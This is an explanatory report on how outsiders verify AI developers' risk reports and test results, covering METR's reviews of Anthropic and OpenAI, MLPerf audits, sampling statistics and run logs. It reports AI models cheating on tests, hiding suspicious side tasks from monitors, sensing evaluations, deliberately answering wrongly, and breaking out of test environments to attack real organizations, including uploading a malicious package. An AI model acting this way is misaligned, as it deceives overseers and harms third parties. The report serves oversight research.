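### March 2026 and the flawed experiment

Anthropic sent METR a sabotage risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on February 11, 2026. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report by March 3, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

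METR published its reviews of both versions of the report and recommends that readers use its review of the original (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore see which faults Anthropic corrected after METR pointed them out, while most investors reading audited accounts can't see such corrections.

METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and METR thought Anthropic had not examined how much this affected the results. METR also had its own evidence from measuring the length of tasks each model could complete. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR had used different software and different methods of detecting cheating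 for the two models, so the comparison is only rough.

Anthropic also told METR privately that there were methodological flaws in the SHADE-Arena experiments behind one of its report's findings, that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The company said the model's true performance was probably lower. The mistake had made the model look more dangerous than it was, so Anthropic had no obvious motive for it. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide its actions, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

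In another case, Anthropic used an automated scan to check whether any training exercises might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the exercises. Anthropic's staff had done a basic review to check that these were no more worrying than the rest, which removed much of METR's uncertainty. METR also recommended extending the automated monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. Monitoring a random 10% of sessions would miss any single incident nine times out of ten.

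### An error that the questions did not reach

In April 2026, about a month after METR finished the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic disclosed an error in the training of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of training episodes, the software that scored the model's work had access to its chain of thought. The same error had affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

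The checklist from the October 2025 review included a question about this kind of exposure. METR's account of the March 2026 process doesn't mention a checklist, but even with one, Anthropic might have given an honest but wrong answer if nobody there had noticed the error yet.

Looking at the training data directly would probably have worked better. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, an Alignment Forum post, suggests that someone inspecting 100 random samples of what the scoring software received would likely have caught the error. If 8% of the samples were affected, the chance that all 100 would be clean is about one in 4,000. However, the inspector would need to know that the software was not supposed to see the reasoning. The post also describes an earlier error in Opus 4.6's training that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so a random check of 100 would have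 less than a 1% chance of finding it.

The errors may not have mattered to METR's conclusion, since the post notes that Anthropic's risk reports don't rely much on being able to monitor the chain of thought. They matter more as evidence about Anthropic's internal controls. The company had exposed the chain of thought to scoring in at least three models, and the reviews were not designed to test the procedures that should have prevented this.

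### A survey of 16 employees

METR's third review examined a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader document about all the company's models. The section covers the risk that AI could automate research and speed up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power within or between countries. If the AI also had dangerous goals of its own, the result could be catastrophic. Anthropic rated this risk "very low".

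Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer show the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

Five of them had originally answered differently. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In correspondence for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR learned that one of the five had never directly given a new answer. Anthropic had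 counted the missing answer as negative. METR had made the same mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative, and discovered the error only when it re-examined the survey.

The survey would have been weak evidence even with a correct count, because the lowest probability that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 could have put the chance at 40% and still chosen "unlikely", so even a unanimous result would not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%.

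The survey's design may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it was one of the company's main ways to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic also followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no reason to think these conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had received only summaries of them. METR was also skeptical that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because it had found in its own randomized trials with software developers that people are bad at this.

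METR also objected that AI might greatly speed up research without fully replacing researchers, for example if it ran and analyzed every experiment while people only chose the direction. No survey of this kind could resolve that objection.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but judged Anthropic's evidence "inadequate" to establish this. METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. METR was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any key field of research. Anthropic had also privately given METR more information, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this helpful but still needed the outside evidence.

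The two judgments are compatible, because one concerns the risk and the other concerns Anthropic's argument. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but its criticism of the argument is more important. In METR's view, the survey Anthropic relied on couldn't show that the risk was very low.

Months of uneventful public use also can't help a developer decide whether to release a model, because they come after the release. METR had relied on similar evidence in March, when it wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. Outsiders also see little of how Anthropic's staff use the model, and automated AI research would probably show up there first. METR's own tests are more useful for future decisions because METR could run them before a release if a developer gave it access in time. A reviewer with only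 Anthropic's documents might have had to withhold its agreement.

The grades also depended on what METR knew from elsewhere, since the same flaw can get a milder grade when METR has other reasons to agree with the main conclusion. METR acknowledges that, without outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the problems critical. The absence of critical problems therefore reflects that evidence as well as Anthropic's reasoning.

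### What Anthropic could keep from the public

In the two sabotage reviews, METR also checked what Anthropic had removed from the public reports. It asked whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any removed text was material to METR's disagreements. In October 2025, it judged the redactions reasonable but asked for a summary of some removed information about how the models differed, and Anthropic added one. In March 2026, it accepted all five redactions but corrected the descriptions of two. Anthropic had labeled one of those two passages as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive.

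This gives readers some assurance that the missing text doesn't contradict the rest. That assurance doesn't cover everything Anthropic left out, because in March METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the facts it shared only in private correspondence.

Anthropic could also review METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. It made no changes in October 2025. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5, and the May review had no redactions. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. Its agreement let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so the absence of a published review would have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block a review.

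Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, had the authority to request an outside review of the company's report but had not done so.

### Building the assessment from scratch

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote its own assessment instead of reviewing a developer's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chain of thought. They also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast AI was improving. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources. It wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential facts it could disclose, and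 then wrote the public report. Because the assessment covers companies rather than particular models, METR can repeat it without waiting for a new release.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. Readers know that four companies finished, but they can't tell whether another withdrew because it expected an unfavorable assessment. This resembles the problem of unreported test runs.

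Companies could also have confidential information removed or anonymized. METR flagged this only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. METR admits that its need for good working relationships influenced these arrangements. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR carried out a second exercise between August and October 2026.

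### What OpenAI changed for gpt-oss

METR had earlier done a narrower methodology review for OpenAI, which was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and retrain. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach the company's "High" danger level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. To find out, its researchers planned to retrain the model as such a user would and test the result. They first tried the method on another model, o4-mini, and showed METR and other reviewers a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of the tests.

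The reviewers could therefore criticize the experiment before OpenAI ran it on gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI considered only suggestions that were relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It did not ask METR whether it should release the model. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model's danger level might therefore depend heavily on this one test. When METR asked for further checks, OpenAI reported that an earlier version of the test had overstated performance, and that it had fixed the problems and retested all the models. It also added training data more like the test, using biology procedures with deliberate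 errors, which made the retrained model a better imitation of what a determined attacker could build.

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR considered five of the six urgent ones implemented. The exception was a request for clear criteria for when a model reaches the High level. OpenAI replied that it considered test results, threats and safeguards together in a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI answered that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them, or how it had recorded them.

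METR could thus help OpenAI improve the test but could not check what result would have counted as dangerous. OpenAI also reviewed METR's account before publication and asked for one material change. While discussing the request for clear criteria, METR had mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. METR removed the reference because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential, so readers know that the two versions differed but not how.

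## Re-running a sample of a developer's results

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports relied largely on documents and the company's answers. A verifier can also repeat some of a developer's tests and compare the scores. The computer industry does this with MLPerf, a set of speed tests for the chips and software that run AI models. Companies run the tests on their own machines, rivals inspect the entries, and outside auditors repeat a few of them. Tests of what a model can do are harder to repeat because the score depends partly on chance and on many details of the setup.

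### How MLPerf checks its entries

Chipmakers and cloud companies use MLPerf scores to win customers. MLPerf's inference tests measure how quickly a system runs a trained model, and a record 24 organizations entered the April 2026 round, according to *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026). AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* (2026) reports that the September round included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The test measured how fast chips could run the model, not whether it could help someone build a weapon.

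MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, supplies a program called LoadGen that sends questions to the machine, times the answers and writes the log, rather than leaving the timing to the companies. In the closed division, meant for direct comparisons, every company must run an equivalent model and reach a set accuracy, so it can't gain much speed by letting the answers get worse. MLPerf also requires each company to hand over its code, its logs and a description of its hardware and software.

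Compliance tests check for particular tricks. One records a random selection of answers during the timed run and compares them with answers from a separate accuracy run, which could expose a machine that is less accurate when timed. Another compares the machine's speed on repeated and unrepeated questions, since a machine that is much faster on repeats is probably storing old answers. However, the companies run these tests themselves and upload the logs. According to MLPerf, a settings file switches LoadGen into test mode. A dishonest company could therefore, in principle, write software that detects the file and stops cheating during the test.

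Rivals are harder to fool. During the review, every company that entered can see all the results and code, and each must review at least one other entry. Anyone who objects must cite the lines of code and the rule they break. If the review committee can't agree on an objection, the companies vote, and each may vote on its own entry. MLPerf describes this as a "balance of interests" and doesn't try to avoid conflicts of interest. A chipmaker that loses sales to a rival's inflated score has a good reason to read that rival's code closely, though it has less reason to object to a shortcut that everyone uses.

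The committee can require a fix, move an entry to the less strict open division or ask the company to withdraw it. It can also waive an error that affects performance by less than 2% if the company promises to correct it next time. In 2022, the committee eventually accepted some object-detection results from Qualcomm and its partners into the open division, and accepted the same systems' results on two other tests into the closed division.

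### Picking entries for audit

MLPerf added randomized third-party audits in October 2020, in a round with 23 organizations and more than 1,200 results, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *MLPerf Inference v0.7 Results* (2020). The inference rules allow up to two audits a round. For the first, the organizers randomly draw a company and then one of its systems. The committee can choose the second by voting on nominations that give a reason, such as a new chip or a surprisingly high score. Only closed-division systems that customers can already buy or rent are eligible.

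If all 24 organizations in the April 2026 round had an eligible system, each had about a 4% chance of being the one picked at random. At two rounds a year, a company would have about a 35% chance of at least one random audit in five years. A company that enters 20 systems is no more likely to be picked than a company that enters one.

According to *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022), the auditor then signs a nondisclosure agreement and either logs in to the machine remotely or watches a shared screen while the company types the commands. A session takes at least four hours and can take several days. The auditor checks that the hardware and software match the entry, picks some of the tests, and has the company run them again. By convention, a speed within 2% of the original counts as a match.

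The auditor can also ask the company to damage the model slightly, for instance by removing one of its layers. A system that is actually running the model should then give bad answers at about the same speed. If the answers stay good, the software is probably retrieving stored answers instead of computing them.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much these checks have caught. The committee's deliberations are confidential, and a company can withdraw its results until a week before publication, after it has seen its rivals' scores. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* says that published results are sometimes changed or invalidated, and links to a log of these changes. But an entry withdrawn before publication would not appear among the published results. After publication, any MLCommons member can challenge a result, and the rules set a threshold of a 5% cumulative loss of performance once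 the fault is fixed.

Companies may also quote unreviewed MLPerf scores, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* requires any comparison to identify which results are verified. No equivalent rule covers developers' announcements of new AI models, which often chart scores that an outsider has reproduced alongside scores that only the developer has measured.

### The chance of catching a false result

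Suppose a developer reports 40 test results, two of them false, and a verifier re-runs five at random. The verifier misses both false results only if all five come from the 38 true ones. In general, if m of n results are false and the verifier re-runs k, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k results from n. With 40 results, two false ones and five re-runs, the chance is 24%. To raise it to 95%, the verifier would have to re-run 31 of the 40.

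| False results among 40 | Chance that 5 re-runs include at least one | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 38 |
| 2 | 24% | 31 |
| 4 | 43% | 21 |
| 10 | 78% | 10 |
| 20 | 98% | 5 |

A small sample will therefore expose a developer whose results are mostly wrong, but will probably miss one that has altered a single score. In tests for dangerous abilities, that may be the score that matters. The calculation also assumes that re-running a false result always exposes it. If it works only half the time, five re-runs have about a 12% chance of exposing at least one of two false results. The sample also cannot include a high score that the developer never reported, because that score is not among the 40.

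A verifier can improve the odds by choosing results that look risky. Say ten of the 40 results are surprising or close to a danger threshold, and both false results are among them. Five random re-runs within that group would have a 78% chance of catching at least one. But if both are among the other 30, the verifier has no chance of catching either. A developer that knows how the verifier chooses can also make a false score look ordinary, for example by reporting 12 instead of 19 when the threshold is 20.

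The verifier could split the sample, with three re-runs from the risky group and two from the rest. The chance of catching at least one false result would then be 53% if both are in the risky group and 13% if both are in the rest. MLPerf also combines the two methods, choosing one audit at random and one based on suspicion. Random choices also let a verifier estimate how common errors are across all the results, which isn't possible with a sample picked for suspicion.

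### Deterrence

Re-runs can also discourage a developer from misreporting. The expected cost of a false result is the probability of exposure multiplied by the penalty, and a developer that cares only about money will misreport if it stands to gain more than that. If hiding one high score lets it release a model early and earn an extra $50 million, and a verifier re-runs five of 40 results at random, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million to deter it. With 20 re-runs, the penalty would have to exceed only $100 million.

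Mild penalties are enough for MLPerf, probably because cheating is likely to be exposed. Rivals can read every entry, so the audits are a backup. AI developers do not open their tests for dangerous capabilities to competitors, and a verifier would have to make up for that with more re-runs or heavier penalties.

Penalties do less to prevent honest mistakes. A developer that doesn't know its scoring script is broken isn't choosing to report wrong results, although the prospect of a re-run might persuade it to check the script more carefully.

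### When two scores differ by chance

A different score on a re-run may not mean that the original was wrong. Suppose the developer reports success on 12 of 100 tasks and the verifier gets 20. If the model had a 16% chance of success on every task, the average of the two runs, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(2 × 0.16 × 0.84 / 100), or about 5.2 percentage points. The eight-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors, and two honestly conducted runs would differ by at least that much more than one time in ten.

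That calculation can overstate how much two runs on the same tasks would differ by chance. A model might always solve ten of the 100 tasks, solve another twenty 30% of the time, and never solve the remaining seventy. Its average is still 16, but almost all the variation comes from the middle twenty, and the standard error of the difference falls to 2.9 points. A gap of eight points is then about 2.8 standard errors, which would be rare by chance. A verifier therefore needs the result for each task as well as the total.

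More runs would also help. If the developer and the verifier each ran the test five times and still averaged 12 and 20, the gap would be almost 3.5 standard errors even under the forgiving calculation. Speed tests need much less allowance for luck, because a machine answers a huge number of questions in one run. MLPerf's first inference rules (2019) required at least 24,576 questions in some tests, to measure within half a percentage point, with 99% confidence, how often a machine met its time limit. Measuring a 12% success rate that precisely would take about 28,000 attempts, or 280 runs of all 100 tasks.

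The same rules state that a company whose machine gives different results from run to run could get a better score by picking its best run. They include a request not to do this, because it is "very naughty and will make the MLPerf community feel sad."

MLPerf's 2% tolerance and the EU's limits for errors in emissions reports would both be far too tight for a score of 12. A verifier could instead flag a gap if one that large would occur by chance at most 5% of the time. But a verifier that re-ran five honest results under this rule would wrongly flag at least one of them about 23% of the time. That is nearly the same as its chance of picking at least one of two false results when it samples five of 40. The verifier should therefore do more runs before accusing the developer of anything. The two should agree on the number of extra runs in advance, so that neither can keep adding runs until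 it gets the result it wants.

A gap that chance could easily explain may still affect a decision. If the developer's threshold is 20, a re-run that reaches 20 is a good reason to test further before release, whether or not anyone misreported the original result of 12.

### OpenAI's o3 and other mismatches

One of two well-known mismatches involving OpenAI's o3 model was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems. When Epoch tested the released model in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. If OpenAI used the 180-problem version available at the time, the gap is about four standard errors, so luck is unlikely to explain it.

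Epoch suggested several other explanations for the gap. OpenAI might have given the model more computing power for each problem or used better software around it, and Epoch's own test used a later version of the benchmark, with 290 problems. OpenAI had said at the announcement that the high score came from an aggressive use of computing power, and its chart showed a lower score close to Epoch's. So the 25% score may well have been accurate, but it was a poor guide to what customers would get.

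ARC Prize, a nonprofit, found a similar gap on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. It tested an early version of o3 for the December announcement, and the model scored 76%, or 88% with about 170 times as much computing power. The released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different and was tuned for use in products. ARC Prize ran both sets of tests, so the gap could not have come from a difference between testers.

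ARC Prize still checks scores that developers announce. In February 2026, Google reported that an upgraded version of Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and cited ARC Prize's verification. Deep Think is a mode that uses extra computing power on each question, so that score, too, applies to a particular setup rather than to every product called Gemini 3.

Outside testers scored o3 lower than OpenAI did, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to show the model at its best. But in a danger test, the developer usually benefits from a low score, so a verifier should worry most about a re-run that comes out higher. A lower score is not necessarily reassuring, because the verifier may have had less computing power, or may have tested the public version, which refuses many hacking requests, while the developer tested a version trained not to refuse.

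### What an exact repeat requires

To repeat a test exactly, the verifier needs the same saved copy of the model, not just the product name, because a developer can update a model without renaming the product. The verifier also needs the instructions given to the model, the tools it could use, the time and computing power allowed for each task, and the settings that control how random its answers are. If the developer let the model try each task ten times and counted any success, the verifier has to do the same.

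The tasks and the scoring also need to match. A corrected answer key or a new version of an AI system that grades the answers can change a score even if the model stays the same. Some variation will remain even when the tasks and scoring match. A model can still give different answers with the deliberate randomness turned off, depending on how the hardware orders its arithmetic. MLPerf's 2019 rules allowed this and only a few other kinds of variation.

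MLPerf entries show that companies can hand over much of this when they have to. AMD provides packaged software, model weights and step-by-step instructions for repeating its September 2026 results. An AI developer would be much less willing to give out the weights of an unreleased model, so a verifier would probably have to run the tests on the developer's computers. The verifier would then need some way to confirm that the model is the one originally tested, such as checking the saved file against a digital fingerprint that the developer recorded at the time of the original test.

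*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that reports on AI evaluations describe the test setup, explain how to interpret the scores and why the test measures the ability in question, and disclose any conflicts of interest and how the auditors were selected. Readers could then judge whether two scores are comparable. This would have helped with FrontierMath. OpenAI had funded the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, but many readers learned this only after the December announcement.

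### Repeating a weak test

An exact repeat can confirm a misleading score. Suppose a model solves 12 hacking tasks with the developer's basic tools but would solve 25 with better ones. The verifier repeats the test five times with the same basic tools and gets 11, 13, 12, 10 and 14. The average is 12, the same as the developer's score, and more runs would only make the verifier more confident in a score that is less than half of what the model could achieve with better tools.

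In 2024, SPEC, a consortium that publishes processor benchmarks, invalidated about 2,600 results for Intel chips. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* traces the decision to an internal SPEC audit of the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the chip. SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler had used advance knowledge of one test to speed it up, according to the notice quoted in ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that most of the results came from machines with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon chips. Anyone who repeated those tests with the same compiler would presumably have got the same high speeds, so finding the fault required examining how the compiler produced them.

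A verifier of AI tests could, like the MLPerf auditor, change something that shouldn't matter, such as the location of the hidden text in a hacking challenge or the names of the files. If the score changes a lot, the model may have been responding to the particular test, perhaps because it had seen the answers in training or had learned to do badly on tasks it recognized. The verifier could also write a few new tasks of the same kind, or give its best testers a day to improve the tools. A higher score after that would show that the model could do better than 12, though not that the developer had reported the 12 dishonestly.

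## Run logs and the problem of unreported tests

A verifier who re-runs a sample of a developer's results can choose only from the results the developer has listed. Auditors call the problem of unlisted items completeness. To find unlisted runs, the verifier needs a good run log and another record to compare it with, just as auditors look outside the ledger for missing debts.

### The lowest of twenty runs

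Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 hacking tasks, and its developer runs the whole test twenty times. The scores will average about 20, which is the threshold for stronger safeguards, and about eleven of the twenty runs will probably reach it. But individual scores have a standard deviation of 4, so the lowest of the twenty will be about 13 on average. A single run has about a 2.5% chance of scoring 12 or less, so the chance that at least one of the twenty does is

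1 − (1 − 0.025)^20 ≈ 40%

The developer could then publish "12 of 100" with a log of that one run, showing the right model, every transcript and correct scoring. A verifier who saw only that log would find nothing wrong. With all twenty logs, the verifier could estimate the model's average score to within about two tasks.

The lowest score would be closer to the average if luck affected fewer tasks. If the model always solved ten tasks, solved another twenty half the time and never solved the rest, it would still average 20, but the lowest score in twenty runs would be about 16.

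A re-run could help here, because the bad luck behind the 12 would probably not repeat. A fresh run would have about a 54% chance of scoring 20 or more. But an exact re-run would not help if the developer had tried twenty prompts and kept the one that worked worst.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Companies have openly chosen among many test results on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Companies there want the highest score instead of the lowest, but the statistics are the same.

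Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these comparisons. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had tested ten. Companies could publish the score of the variant they released and keep the other scores private.

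The researchers could not see the private scores, so they estimated the advantage indirectly. In a simulation, choosing the best of several variants raised the expected score, though the paper gives the gain as about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

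Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that choosing among 50 variants would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said this gain would shrink toward zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, that any company could test private variants, and that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

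Given the overlap, chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. But a company that submits two copies and publishes the better score still gains an advantage from chance over a company that submits one. New votes remove this advantage because they come in after the company has chosen, but the company can still benefit from using private tests to find the variant that Arena's voters like best.

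Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may still test several unreleased variants and withdraw them. If a company releases a model it tested privately, the site marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy does not require companies to disclose how many variants they tried.

The operators know how many tests were run because every test goes through their website. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public ones. When a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities on its own computers, usually no outsider has a list of the tests.

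### What a usable log holds

AI agents are models that use tools and take many steps to finish a task, so testing them produces especially long logs. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide the record into what the agent received, did and produced. They also want the grader's instructions and decision included. For a danger test, a log would need at least the following.

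| Contents | What a verifier could check |
|---|---|
| A hash of the model file, which is a short fingerprint calculated from its contents | Whether this is the model the developer released |
| Prompts, tools, settings and limits on time and computing power | How hard the developer tried to bring out the model's abilities |
| The full transcript, with a label showing who took each action | How the model succeeded or failed |
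| The scores and the version of the grading software | Whether the developer applied the scoring rule correctly |
| A run number and start and end times | Whether there are gaps, and whether the developer set the threshold first |
| Aborted, failed and ungraded runs, with reasons | Whether the developer dropped unwelcome results |

Aborted runs matter because a developer could watch a model solve 15 of the first 60 tasks, stop the test and record a software crash. Researchers often leave such runs out of what they publish. *Rollout Cards* proposes a standard for publishing the records of agent tests together with the rules used to report them. Liu (2026) writes in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that none of the 50 code repositories examined in *Rollout Cards* reported failed or skipped runs.

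A developer should probably keep its logs for at least as long as anyone uses the model or relies on the test. Storing them would usually cost little. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) logged 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments) from 21,730 attempts at tasks. As plain text, those logs would take up roughly 10 gigabytes.

Researchers can also use old records to answer questions that nobody asked at the time. METR (2026) paid software maintainers to review stored code from earlier tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Kirgis and colleagues report that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests.

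### What transcripts showed that scores hid

Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks and used AI to search some of the transcripts. In eight cases, an agent had found the answer to a research task online, sometimes in a copy of the benchmark itself. Other agents wrote plausible answers directly into their code to pass the checks. An agent booking flights used the wrong credit card, which a pass-or-fail score would count the same as a harmless failure. The researchers had already paid for the runs when the search also revealed that one agent program had test examples in its instructions, and they withdrew the results.

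SWE-bench had a similar leak. Each task gives an agent a copy of an open-source project with a bug to fix. Some copies included the project's later history, and in 2025 researchers reported that agents were looking up the human programmers' fix there. The benchmark's maintainers had tried to remove this history and issued a patch when they learned they had failed. But *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that models again consulted the later history in new runs.

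The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from the developer Poolside, says that all four agent benchmarks it used had leaks of this kind or let agents search the web for solutions. Poolside removed the leaked history, then had an AI judge and people check its own runs, and found no significant cheating. In a transcript from Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, a model tried to download a project's history from the internet to find the fix. The download failed, so the attempt would not have shown up in the score.

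These shortcuts raise scores, but errors that lower scores are more worrying in a test for dangerous capabilities, and researchers have found several in transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks in TAU-bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents. When they excluded those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40%. They also cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high score would be penalized and that it should answer incorrectly on purpose. Mohl and colleagues cite work by Britain's AI Security Institute that found a model refused about 30% of its tasks. If a model that scored 12 of 100 had refused 30 tasks, it would have solved about 17% of the 70 it attempted.

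Liu's study shows how a benchmark can accidentally record successes as failures. He reanalyzed Kapoor and colleagues' public logs for TAU-bench Airline without rerunning any agents. One agent program often ended its conversations in a way that did not start the grader, so the grader scored only 51% of its attempts and the system recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded all the attempts, the program's success rate on the affected tasks rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with a rival program. Most of the rise came from tasks that an agent could pass by leaving the database unchanged, but in 23 attempts the agent had made the required change and received no credit. Kapoor's team confirmed the error within five weeks and added a warning to the leaderboard.

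In a hacking test, the same mistake could make a dangerous model look safe. As a safeguard, Liu suggests publishing the score together with the share of attempts that reached the grader. Even a complete log can be wrong about who took each action. Liu found that 68% of the airline records listed the grader's actions as the agent's own. In 58 records, the log showed the agent carrying out the entire correct solution when it had used no tools.

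### How much reading is enough

Agent tests can use 100 million to a billion tokens per task, so people cannot read everything. Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners to look for four kinds of flaw and compared them with human reviewers. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of cases in which a model had access to the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42%. GPT-5.4 caught 74% of cases involving broken tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17%. The scanners also flagged many transcripts in which the human reviewers saw no problem.

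The researchers calculate that people could rule out a flaw affecting 5% or more of the runs by reading about 75 transcripts and finding no example of it. A scanner would have to read about 120, because the researchers assume that scanners catch only half of flaws, while people catch 80%. The *OWE-Bench* (2026) team went further with its engineering benchmark. AI reviewers read every attempt in the audited runs, people checked each finding that counted, and the team published a list of deliberate attempts to cheat.

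A reader can't find something that the log doesn't contain. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) used an AI judge to look for cheating in records from another benchmark, whose own auditors had already identified 11 cheating runs. The judge flagged ten of them and missed the other, whose record didn't include the script that prepared the agent's training data.

### Break-ins found in stored transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic searched stored test transcripts and found three real break-ins by its models. The search followed OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review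 on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

In each case, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real organizations while looking for the hidden text in a capture-the-flag exercise. In one incident, it uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The post does not explain how OpenAI discovered its own incident.

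The three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, so searching for signs of internet access was much more useful than checking at random. The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic would have lost the evidence if it had deleted transcripts after 60 days. But nobody noticed the problem in the logs for months, and Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs as the tests ran would have helped reveal it sooner.

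### Proving that a log has not changed

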